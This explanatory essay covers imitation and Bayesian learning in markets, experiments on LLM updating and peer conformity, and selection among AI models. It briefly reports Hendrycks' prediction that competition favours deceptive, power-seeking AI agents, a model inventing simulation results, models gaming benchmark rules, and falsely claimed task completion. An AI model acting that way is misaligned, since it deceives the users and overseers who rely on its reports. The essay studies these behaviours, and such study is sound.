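| Firms in the market | Output | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Two optimisers | 30 each | 900 each |
| Two imitators | 45 each | 0 each |
| An imitator and an optimiser | 45 and 22.5 | 1,013 and 506 |

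*Imitators and optimizers in Cournot oligopoly* (Schipper, 2009) shows that imitators earn more than optimisers in the long run when the two kinds of firm share a market. The optimiser responds to the imitator's output by cutting its own, and so earns half as much as the imitator. Schipper's optimisers are short-sighted, because they respond only to the last round and don't consider how their rivals will react.

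Whether selection favours imitators depends on which firms it compares. Suppose there are many separate markets, each with two firms matched at random, and a rule spreads if it earns more on average across all the markets. When imitators are rare, they nearly always face optimisers and earn more than average. As they become common, they meet one another more often, and in those markets they earn nothing. With the profits in the table, their share settles at about 18%, so most firms are optimisers even though an imitator earns more than any optimiser it meets.

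Ding and colleagues study a single market in which firms sometimes adopt a rival's rule after comparing average profits. Schipper had conjectured that imitators would take over, but Ding and colleagues prove that either rule can become the only one in use.

In the example above, suppose two imitators have earned nothing for nine rounds, and one switches to optimising. It earns 506 in its first round. The remaining imitator earns 1,013 in that round, but its average over all ten is 101. Optimising therefore looks better on average earnings, and the remaining imitator may adopt it. This shows how a rule can gain from being judged on a short record, though it isn't the only way for optimisers to take over, because tied firms can also switch.

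### When imitation is hard to beat

Imitation does well against opponents far cleverer than Schipper's optimisers. In an experiment with similar two-firm markets, people played against computers that used various learning rules. On average, the people easily beat every program except the one that copied the more successful player. This result led Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2012), in *Unbeatable imitation*, to ask when any opponent could do better against an imitator.

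Duersch and colleagues study an imitator that keeps its current action unless its opponent earned strictly more in the last round, in which case it copies the opponent. The opponent knows this rule, can plan any number of rounds ahead, never makes mistakes and tries only to maximise its lead over the imitator. They prove that in two-player games where both players have the same options and payoffs, this lead can grow without limit only if the game contains a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

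The opponent can get ahead only by playing an action that beats the imitator's current one, and the imitator then copies it. To gain again, the opponent needs another action that beats the copied one. If the number of actions is finite, the opponent can keep gaining for ever only if the actions form a cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, an imitator that starts with rock loses to paper, copies paper, loses to scissors, and continues to lose every round in this way.

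Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other, has no such cycle. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0. The opponent can gain a lead of 3 by driving straight while the imitator swerves. But the imitator then drives straight too, and the lead never grows.

Duersch and colleagues show in the 2010 working paper that in many other games the opponent's total lead can never exceed the most one player can gain on the other in a single round. These games include the prisoner's dilemma, arms races and some coordination games.

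"Unbeatable" here means only that the imitator doesn't fall far behind its opponent. In chicken, after the opponent's one gain, both players get nothing in every later round, though they could have had 3 each round by swerving. In the prisoner's dilemma, the imitator responds to one betrayal by betraying in every later round. An imitator can therefore do well if selection compares it only with its opponent, but badly if the comparison is with players in other games who cooperate.

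The result also depends on the number of players and on small details of the rule. Duersch and colleagues give an example with three firms, one of them an imitator, and the same prices and costs as above. At first the other two produce 22.5 units each and the imitator produces nothing, so the two earn 1,013 each. When the imitator copies them, one of the two produces 68 units and the other produces nothing. The price falls below cost, so the firm that produced nothing does best, with a profit of zero, and the imitator copies it. The two can repeat this for ever, taking turns to produce the 68 units at a loss of only 34.

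An imitator can also be exploited if it copies rivals who earned exactly as much as it did. Suppose two firms compete on price, customers buy from the cheaper one, and the imitator sells at cost. The rival could raise its own price, sell nothing and wait for the imitator to follow, since both firms would be earning zero profit. The rival could then undercut the imitator step by step until the price was back at cost, and start again.

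*Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) reports that researchers have recently identified a class of many-player games in which the same imitation rule is unbeatable, so more players don't always make imitators exploitable.

The table lists the learners that each measure of success tends to favour in the models above.

| What selection rewards | Which learners it favours |
|---|---|
| Wealth that compounds | Those who bet their true beliefs and have the lowest relative entropy |
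| The wealth of a group that shares winnings from separate bets | Bold learners who maximise expected wealth |
| Low squared error | Accurate learners, with little penalty for dismissing rare events |
| Right answers only | Anyone who usually picks the likelier option, including majority copiers when the majority is right |
| Finishing first | Exaggerators, especially when there are few events or few winners |
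| Making the same choice as others | Those who best predict the crowd, often by following it |
| Doing better than a direct rival | Those who copy a more successful rival, unless the game contains a rock-paper-scissors cycle |
| Average profit across many two-firm markets | A mixture, with about 18% imitators in the example above |

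## How present AI systems weigh evidence and the opinions of others

Each learner in the models above follows one fixed rule. Nobody writes such a rule into a large language model, a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions or, as an agent, carry out tasks over many steps. Researchers have to study its behaviour to work out how it learns, but Bayesian and conformist learners can behave alike. Most recent experiments therefore test for the two kinds of learning separately. Some check whether a language model's probabilities change as Bayes' rule requires, and others check how it responds when its peers disagree with it.

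### Do the probabilities hang together?

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) built a test on the martingale property of Bayesian forecasts. The property is that imagined data don't change the forecast on average, because they contain no information. Suppose a learner initially treats every chance of heads as equally likely, then sees six heads in ten tosses. Its forecast for heads is now 7/12, or 58.3%. If it imagines one more toss, the forecast rises to 61.5% after a head and falls to 53.8% after a tail. The average of the two, weighted by the learner's own probabilities of heads and tails, is still 58.3%.

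Falck and colleagues had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 generate imaginary data. In some settings the models' forecasts held steady over short runs of this data but drifted over longer ones, even though the data gave them no new information. Falck and colleagues concluded that these models do not learn from examples in a prompt as a Bayesian would. Larger models may come closer. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models from five families before any instruction training, and found that the larger and more capable ones updated more consistently with Bayes' theorem.

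*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied the same property to models that reason step by step. GPT-4o rated how strongly each step of a model's reasoning favoured a claim, from 0 to 1. The Martingale Score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in belief from the starting belief. For a Bayesian it should be zero, because nobody should be able to predict which way a Bayesian's mind will change. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of six models, three kinds of question and three prompts. The average was 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for contested opinions. With a score of 0.103, if a model starts out 30% confident of one claim and 80% confident of another, the gap widens by about five points with each step of reasoning.

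A positive score alone doesn't prove bias. A Bayesian expects its own probabilities not to change on average, but across real questions the average change is zero only if the starting probabilities were well calibrated. A model that was cautious at first and became more confident for good reasons would also score above zero. On forecasting questions, though, higher scores went with worse forecasts, which counts against this explanation. Models with a score of about 0.04 did worse than someone who always answers 50%. Telling models to think critically lowered the average score only from 0.075 to 0.072. Debate between two copies of a model did better on forecasting questions, where none of the 18 scores differed reliably from zero.

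### What reasoning and tools change

More recent models can do much better when the problem is well defined. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gave the prior and the exact probability of each result for each class. The model chose experiments, received the results and stated its updated probabilities.

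When five models had to answer immediately, all of them ended up giving the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than a perfect Bayesian that chose its own experiments. When three of the models could write out their reasoning first, their probabilities came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the perfect Bayesian throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

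In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so the model has to simulate it. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that it needed a simulation but could not run one, so it made up the results. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the Bayesian.

These experiments test updating, but a Bayesian also needs a list of hypotheses that contains the truth, and here the prompt always supplied one. In markets, whether a Bayesian survives depends on that list. Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions, where a model has to think of the candidate animals itself. In that game, they could check only whether the model's probabilities agreed with its own judgements about each answer. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B's probabilities stayed mostly consistent with its judgements for up to ten questions.

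Models also gave inconsistent probabilities in separate conversations. Suppose a model says in one chat that a team has a 60% chance of winning a match, and in another that the opposing team has a 50% chance. If a draw is impossible, someone could sell the model a ticket on each team for a total of 1.10. Only one ticket would pay out 1, so the model would lose 0.10 whoever won. When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate chats, they could construct sure losses like this in more than half the cases for nearly every model and type of error. When they asked within a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. So copies of a model working in separate chats may not act like one Bayesian, even if each copy does.

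### Training a model to imitate a Bayesian

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) asked models to recommend one of three flights to a simulated traveller with hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. After each of five rounds, the model saw which flight the traveller wanted. A Bayesian program that started with every set of preferences equally likely was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and human participants from 39% to 47%. Several smaller models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without specific training often rely on simple assumptions, such as that everyone wants the cheapest option.

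Qiu and colleagues then trained copies of three small models further in one of two ways. Some copies learned to imitate an assistant that always chose the right flight, and others learned to imitate the Bayesian program, including its mistakes. None of the copies was trained on hotels or shopping. The table gives the range of accuracy across the three models after the last round.

| Task | No further training | Trained on right answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
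|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 37–38% | 53–62% | 68–76% |
| Hotels | 36–41% | 48–56% | 59–66% |
| Web shopping | 43–59% | 61–66% | 69–73% |

A model learns better from the Bayesian's educated guesses than from correct answers because, in the early rounds, the right flight depends on preferences that the model has had no chance to learn. The Bayesian's guess depends only on what the traveller has chosen so far, so a model that imitates it can learn how to use that evidence.

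About two thirds to three quarters of the improvement on flights, measured in percentage points, carried over to hotels. That is a good deal of transfer, but in all three tasks the model infers one user's fixed preferences from a series of choices. We can't tell from these tasks whether the training would help with a different kind of problem, such as noticing that a user's preferences had changed.

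When the travellers were 500 real people, the trained models did better than the Bayesian program they roughly imitated. The program was again misspecified, because it assumed that people's choices would match their stated preferences, and they often didn't.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined what the training had changed inside these models. The Gemma model trained on the Bayesian's guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian 84% of the time, against 69% for the one trained on right answers. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model, as expected of a Bayesian. Using a simple statistical reader of the models' internal activity, the researchers recovered beliefs about the traveller's preferences from both models, but those from the model with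 the Bayesian teacher were more accurate. Transplanting those beliefs into the other model improved its recommendations, but they were still not as good as those of the model with the Bayesian teacher. The Bayesian teacher had apparently improved both the model's beliefs and how it used them to choose.

### How often models give in to their peers

Experiments on conformity in AI models mostly follow Solomon Asch's. The researcher asks a model a question, then asks again after showing it wrong answers attributed to others. Asch's human participants gave in to a unanimous group on about 32% of the trials in which the group was wrong, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

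In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 openly available models on three sets of questions. MMLU tests general knowledge and GPQA tests difficult science, both by multiple choice, while SimpleQA asks for short facts from memory. The table gives the share of correct answers that models dropped in favour of a wrong answer from their peers.

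| What the model was shown | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| A wrong majority and one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers who agree on a wrong answer | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| The same, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| The same, with a brief reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

Larger groups of peers were more persuasive. In at least 21 of the 23 models, peers who claimed to be certain changed fewer of the model's answers than peers who only stated their own.

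Some of the dropped answers were lucky guesses. But even among answers that a model had kept against a single wrong peer, Hussain and Nielbo found that four peers overturned 14.7% on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

Models that were more accurate on MMLU gave in less often (a correlation of −0.64), while the number of parameters a model used made no difference. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) seems to conflict with this, because it found that larger models were more independent. Faced with six wrong peers, the Qwen2 model with 7 billion parameters gave up 95% of its correct answers, while the version with 72 billion gave up only 29%. But within one family, the larger model usually has more knowledge too, so knowledge could explain both results.

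The newest models also conform to others' answers, at least when several answers are reasonable. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 and 4 series on ten sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled each gap 100 times alone. It then chose between words after reading that one to ten other participants had all picked the one it had chosen less often.

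When other participants chose a word the model had sometimes written itself, one participant made the model 22 percentage points likelier to choose it, and ten made it 49 points likelier. If the model had never written the word but the meaning was close, ten participants made it 30 points likelier to choose it. If the meaning was very different, they had no effect. The models behaved a little like a Bayesian whose prior gives some words a probability of zero, so that no number of votes can raise that probability. Going from five participants to ten added less than three points, whereas independent witnesses would normally keep adding evidence. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that a few agents could lead a model through several small, plausible steps to an answer it would reject outright, but they didn't test this.

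### When giving in is justified

In these experiments the researcher makes the peers give wrong answers, and the model has no way of knowing this. Suppose a model and four peers each get 75% of four-option questions right, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly across the three wrong options. If the four peers agree on one option and the model prefers another, the peers are 729 times as likely to be right as the model, so a Bayesian would switch. But if the peers are copies that always give the same answer, they count as one opinion, and the two answers are equally likely to be right.

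By that standard, models that keep about three quarters of their correct MMLU answers when four peers disagree aren't especially gullible. They may be more confident in those answers than their average accuracy suggests, or they may give the peers' answers the weight of far fewer than four independent sources.

A fair test also has to include peers who are right, so Hussain and Nielbo measured how often a model corrected a wrong answer when its peers agreed on the right one.

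| | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct answer against wrong peers | 74.9% | 41.1% | 17.8% |
| Took a correct answer from right peers | 59.6% | 70.0% | 94.3% |

The models' own accuracy falls from roughly 75% on MMLU to 37% on GPQA and 9% on SimpleQA, and they follow others more as it falls. Perreault and colleagues' Bayesian learners also put more weight on social evidence when their own evidence was poor. Models that are nearly always wrong on SimpleQA have good reason to follow others, so their giving up 71% of their correct answers there isn't good evidence of irrationality.

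Prompts that tell a model to stand firm also make it less likely to accept good advice. Weng and colleagues' Reflection prompt helped models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers, but the models accepted 15.3 points fewer of their peers' corrections. This improves accuracy only if the model is right in about twice as many of the disagreements as its peers are. Hussain and Nielbo's prompt, which asked models to decide purely on the merits, did no better.

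Reasoning before replying was the only thing that helped models both keep correct answers and accept corrections, and it did so only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer. In those subjects, models kept their correct answers 7.2 percentage points more often and accepted corrections 9.6 points more often. Reasoning made no reliable difference in subjects that depend on memory, because it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

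A group's past record also affects how models respond to its answers. In one of Weng and colleagues' tests, six peers answered several questions correctly and then got one wrong. On that last question, Llama 3 70B gave up 44% of the answers it had got right alone, compared with 15% when the peers had no history. In another test, the peers got the earlier questions wrong and the last one right. On that last question, five leading models gave up an average of 47% of the answers they had got right alone, even though every peer now agreed with those answers.

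Nobody told the models which earlier answers were correct, so they had to judge the peers' reliability themselves. A Bayesian who had noticed that a group was always wrong would also treat its agreement as evidence that an answer was wrong. The models' reaction is therefore partly sensible, but it overrode reasoning that had given them the right answer.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that models in a group discussion moved towards their peers' answers more than people did. Following a majority with a better answer was associated with better group results, but following a worse majority even once could turn the group's gain into a loss.

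### Populations of models

Small tendencies can build up when agents respond to one another instead of to a script. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) let agents interact repeatedly and found that shared conventions arose without anyone imposing them. The population could also come to favour one convention even if its members showed no preference when tested alone. This bias arose as the agents accumulated different memories of their encounters.

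In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment, a well-known 2006 study of herding in people, with language models. In the original, visitors to a website could download any of 48 unfamiliar songs, and only some of them saw how often others had downloaded each song. Hashemi and colleagues gave 13 models the titles and lyrics of 48 new songs. Each agent chose four titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend.

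For each model, 1,440 agents chose songs independently. Another 16 groups of 720 agents saw running totals of the choices made earlier in their own group. Half of these groups saw the songs in random order, and the other half saw the most popular songs first.

The download totals changed the outcome far more for models than for people. When songs appeared in random order, their popularity among models moved about nine times as far from the independent choices as it had among people, measured by relative entropy. When popular songs came first, it moved about four times as far, and for all 13 models the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. Among people, early mistakes tended to fade, and in 15 of the 16 groups later downloads matched the songs' independent appeal more closely than earlier ones had. Models showed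 no consistent correction, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first.

Models that reason before answering herded less, and GPT-5 was close to the human figure when popular songs came first. The comparison with people is rough, because the models read lyrics, while people listened to music and could sample as many songs as they liked. There is also no right answer about which song to recommend, so an agent that followed the totals wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The stronger finding is that groups of the same model, given the same songs, ended up with very different favourites.

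Models can also act alike without watching one another. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose carriers. These agents start with the same prior, so in effect they form a cascade before any of them has chosen. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, like the agreement of the four copies.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) raises a serious objection to much of this research. It argues that a prompt listing how many others chose each answer looks so much like a classic psychology experiment that leading models recognise it and respond accordingly. When the study replaced such a list with a round-table discussion between agents, an earlier finding of herd behaviour shrank considerably and in some set-ups disappeared. Scripted experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how often agents conform during real work. The objection is weaker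 for Music Lab, where the totals came from other agents' real choices, although the agents still saw them as a list of numbers.

### The same model on different tasks

Models differ greatly in how often they conform, which an average rate obscures. Across the 23 models Hussain and Nielbo tested, the share of correct MMLU answers that a model abandoned when four peers answered wrongly ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports rates from 8% to 90% across four models, and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters conformed much less often than one with 27 billion.

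A model's independence also depends on the task. Yi-1.5-34B was the most resistant to its peers' answers on both multiple-choice tests, MMLU and GPQA, but it gave up 63% of its correct answers on SimpleQA. The models ranked in almost the same order on the two multiple-choice tests but in quite a different order on SimpleQA, where they had nothing to check an answer against. A developer who picked the most independent model on a science test could therefore end up with one that often adopts its peers' wrong answers about names and dates.

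## Whether the results hold for AI systems that are copied, retrained or retired

A developer who tests several models, keeps the best and retires the rest is selecting among learners, as a market does. In the market models, wealth moves between traders according to the logarithm of the probability each gave to what happened, and nobody intervenes to correct a trader's hypotheses. AI developers, by contrast, copy successful models exactly, retrain others and judge them by many kinds of score.

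### Three conditions for selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that natural selection is likely to shape AI systems. The argument relies on three conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Web browsers meet all three conditions even though they have no genes. Chrome won users from Internet Explorer, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome. AI models also meet the conditions, since developers build many different models, base new ones on old ones and imitate whatever sells.

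Hendrycks also predicts that competition will favour AI agents that deceive people, seek power and observe only weak constraints. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better, and companies that use such agents may overtake those that don't.

It is hard to dispute that AI systems meet the three conditions, but this shows only that selection happens, not which traits it favours. A betting market and a public vote on chatbots both meet the conditions and can favour different learners. Hendrycks lists both being useful and merely appearing useful as traits that could help an AI system spread. The prediction about deceptive agents therefore needs separate evidence about what helps an AI system gain users or copies. Hendrycks calls the scenario illustrating this prediction speculative and far from certain.

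Developers base new AI systems on successful old ones, so AI populations have inheritance, which Innocenti and Rozzi's model lacks. Small differences in survival can therefore compound.

### Exact copies and short tests

A trader with better forecasts gains on rivals gradually, but a developer can replace every model in use with copies of the current leader in one step. This makes selection much faster, but it also makes the outcome depend more on luck.

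Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a developer uses the logarithmic score to compare a forecaster who says 70% with one who says 60%. On each question the accurate forecaster gains 0.154 on the other if the event happens and loses 0.288 if it doesn't, so its lead grows by 0.0216 on average. The standard deviation is 0.202 per question, more than nine times as large. Over n questions the expected lead grows in proportion to n, but the standard deviation grows only with √n. By the normal approximation,

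chance that the less accurate forecaster is ahead = Φ(−0.107 × √n)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. After 50 questions this is about 22%, and after 1,000 it is less than 0.1%. But a rival who says 69% would still be ahead well over a third of the time after 1,000 questions. The developer would need about 23,000 questions to bring that chance down to 5%.

Early bad luck does limited harm in a market. If the event happens in only 30 of the first 50 rounds, an accurate trader who started with as much wealth as the 60% trader still holds 24% of their combined wealth and can recover. A forecaster cannot recover if the developer deletes it for scoring lower. Suppose the accurate forecaster faces a new rival that says 60% in each 50-question test, and the developer keeps only the winner. The accurate forecaster then has less than a 10% chance of lasting ten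 tests. If the developer kept every forecaster and added up the scores over all 500 questions, the accurate one would come out ahead about 99% of the time.

Developers have used both approaches. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) trained several networks at once with different settings, such as how fast each one learns. From time to time, they replaced a weaker network's parameters and settings with those of a better one, changed the settings slightly at random and continued training.

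A toy example from Jaderberg and colleagues shows why copying another network and then changing settings can help. The score is 1.2 − (a² + b²), and both a and b start at 0.9. One network's settings let it reduce only a, and the other's let it reduce only b, so each gets stuck at 0.39. But if a network copies one that has reduced a to zero, and then switches to settings that let it reduce b, it can reach the maximum of 1.2. The researchers report faster learning and better final results in games, translation and image generation. They also acknowledge that the method is greedy, since it favours whichever network is ahead at the time.

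*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It archives every agent that still runs and can still edit code, so one unlucky test score does not eliminate an agent. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. Descendants provide more test results than a single agent can, and an agent that scores well may still be hard to improve.

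Copies also share their errors. If a thousand copies of one forecaster all give a probability of 60%, averaging their forecasts doesn't correct any error. In the market models, the crowds that beat their best member did so because their members erred in different directions.

### Deliberate retraining

In the basic market model, selection can only move wealth towards beliefs that some trader already holds, whereas developers can create models with new ones. The Price equation, a general formula for how traits change in a population, separates the two effects. Hendrycks uses it to argue that evolution needs no biology. In words, it is

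change in the average = change from some variants spreading more than others + average change between each variant and its successors

where the last average gives more weight to the variants that spread more.

Suppose a company divides its work equally between a model that forecasts 50% and one that forecasts 60%, when the correct forecast is 70%. It then gives three quarters of the work to the better model, which raises the average forecast from 55% to 57.5%. Next, it replaces both models with retrained versions that forecast 10 points higher, which raises the average to 67.5%. Selection contributed 2.5 points and retraining 10, and selection alone could not have raised the average above 60%.

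Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, base their main objection to Hendrycks on this kind of directed change. They accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that it is less so when designers foresee the effects of their changes, make large leaps and borrow ideas from competitors. They compare AI to domesticated animals, which people have bred for traits such as docility, and conclude that even ruthless competition between AI companies needn't produce selfish systems.

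The objection also limits what the survival theorems can predict about AI. A Bayesian whose prior excludes the truth vanishes because nobody adds the missing hypothesis, but a developer who notices the problem can add it. Rival companies can also copy a good learning method, even if the model that introduced it has been retired.

Directed change can also come from AI systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a language model proposes the changes to each agent's code. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes later systems, such as Hyperagents, that can also rewrite the procedure they use to modify themselves.

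### Training on log loss

AI development matches the market models most closely in how language models first learn. A model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, and training adjusts the model to reduce this loss.

If two models started with equal wealth and bet these probabilities in a market on the next word, the log of their wealth ratio would be the difference between their total losses. A model whose loss was 0.02 lower per word would be about 55 times as rich as the other after 200 words.

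Markets and training are scored the same way, but a market moves money between traders, while training changes the parameters of a single network. Training can therefore arrive at forecasts that no competitor held at the start.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this kind of training can produce something close to a Bayesian. Suppose a network trains on a huge number of coins, half of which come up heads 50% of the time and half 80%, predicting each toss from that coin's earlier tosses. The first toss comes up heads for 65% of the coins, and among those coins the second toss comes up heads 68.5% of the time. The network therefore minimises its log loss by predicting 68.5% after one head, as would a Bayesian who began by thinking the two kinds of coin equally likely. It can learn this forecast from the frequencies in its training data,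 without explicitly applying Bayes' rule.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on prediction problems and on games in which agents chose between uncertain rewards. The trained agents behaved like ideal Bayesian agents and had a similar computational structure, in that each kind of agent could approximately simulate the other. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports that later work also found near-optimal Bayesian behaviour in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

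According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), the result holds only if the network can represent the Bayesian solution and training finds it. The paper also explains that the set of training tasks serves as the prior. A network trained on the two kinds of coin would therefore be misspecified for a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time, just as a Bayesian with only those two hypotheses would be.

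These studies show that training on log loss can produce near-Bayesian learners when researchers control the tasks. Large language models learn from text that isn't neatly divided into such tasks, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 departed from Bayesian behaviour in Falck and colleagues' tests.

Being nearly Bayesian may also not be enough where wealth compounds, because even a tiny loss on each bet adds up, as it did for the traders who paid for research. Someone using the same network to answer questions would probably never notice a loss that small.

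### Scores that developers and customers use

After this first stage, models compete on benchmark scores and price. Many benchmarks count only right answers, so a model gets no credit for expressing the right degree of uncertainty. In Klumpp's simulations, a tiny penalty for computation was enough to make selection favour the simpler learner. Similarly, customers could choose the simpler of two AI models of almost equal quality because it is cheaper.

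Developers can also retrain a model to suit the test. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report about Arena, AI developers found in 2026 that their models could score highly by catering to a benchmark's rules without having the ability it was meant to test. Arena, a company that ranks models by public vote, has since added an alignment ranking that checks whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

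The survival theorems assume that the score used for selection never changes. Here, the people selecting models changed the score, partly because models had learned to exploit older tests. A benchmark may therefore be replaced before any long-run result about it applies.

### Agents that bet their own money

Retiring a model doesn't transfer its wealth to a rival. Easley and colleagues explain that their results depend on past winnings increasing what a learner can invest next. Where agents are simply paid each round, a slower learner can keep earning indefinitely. If two agents get $1 for each right answer, and one is right 70% of the time and the other 65%, the weaker agent will receive about 48% of their combined earnings, however long they work.

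Revenue can compound indirectly, because a developer that earns more can spend more on its next model. But then how much each developer reinvests also matters, just as patient traders can outlast more accurate ones.

AI agents with their own trading accounts resemble the market models more closely. In the first season of the Alpha Arena contest, in October and November 2025, six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231 and GPT-5 with $4,126, a loss of 59%. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives GPT-5's loss as 63%.

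The six models began with a total of $60,000 and ended with $42,298. Nearly $18,000 went to outside traders and fees, whereas in a closed market the losers' money would have passed to the winners. The ranking also depended on the contest. DeepSeek came second in Alpha Arena with a small profit, but a DeepSeek model had the largest loss, 15.1%, in the six-week trial described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*. Qwen did best in both.

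In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to bet on real events for 57 days on Kalshi, a prediction market. All six lost money. The losses for the last 23 days in this table are calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | First 34 days | Last 23 days | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% |
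| GPT-5.2 | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −26.8% | −5.5% | −30.8% |

The two models with the largest losses in the first period had the smallest in the second. If a developer had retired them after 34 days and kept the three leaders, two of those three would then have lost the most. These losses may be a poor measure of how well any of the models forecast, because the models made very different numbers of trades, from 129 to 886.

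Trading costs also complicate the results. Zhang and colleagues note that a contract bought for 50 cents may sell for only 48, a loss of 4%. A model that put 15% of its account into such a contract and sold it straight away would lose 0.6% of the account. Forty such trades would cost it 21%, even if its forecasts were as good as the market's. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replayed past trading on Kalshi and found that fees and losing bets can ruin careless traders, while a strategy that accounts for fees can stay competitive when prices are volatile.

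The same six models also traded on another prediction market, Polymarket, for four weeks. They lost an average of 1.1% of their money, compared with 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks. Grok 4.1 Fast did best, breaking even by making no trades. Selecting for right answers would have favoured different models from selecting for wealth. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets but lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost 0.09%.

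Zhang and colleagues' benchmark measured how well models traded but didn't select among them, although they write that it creates "natural selection pressure" because accurate models make money and inaccurate ones lose it. Each model traded from a separate account, and no model's share of the capital grew because a rival lost. Towards the end, four newer models joined with $10,000 each in simulated money. One was the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, even though Gemini 3 Pro had lost 30.5%.

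The rules also reduced the reward for accuracy, because no model could put more than 15% of its account into one market. If a model correctly assigns a 90% chance to an event priced at 60 cents, the Kelly stake is 75% of its account, which would raise log wealth by 0.226 per bet on average. At the 15% limit, the gain is only 0.070. The limit also protects overconfident models from the large losses that would eliminate them in the market models.

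Zhang and colleagues found that models whose first bet on each market was more often right tended to finish with more money, while the amount of research a model did made no clear difference. The contest had only six models, so this is weak evidence that more accurate models earn more. It doesn't support Bayesian over conformist learning, because the contest didn't show how any of the models formed its beliefs.

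The table compares these cases with the basic market model.

| Process | Score | What happens to the less successful | Source of new variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic market model | Log of the probability given to what happened | They lose wealth to rivals | None |
| Training on log loss | The same | The network's parameters change | Training itself |
| Population-based training | Whatever the developer chooses | Copies of better networks replace them | Further training and random changes to settings |
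| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding tests | They stay in the archive, with fewer chances to reproduce | Changes proposed by a language model |
| Trading contests | Money in the account | They lose money, partly to outsiders and fees | New models from developers |

### Breeding or an open ecosystem

In nearly all these cases, people decide what counts as success. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls this domestication and contrasts it with "feral" AI, which reproduces without human supervision. Boudry points out that even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents' chances of reproducing depend on two sets of coding problems that people chose.

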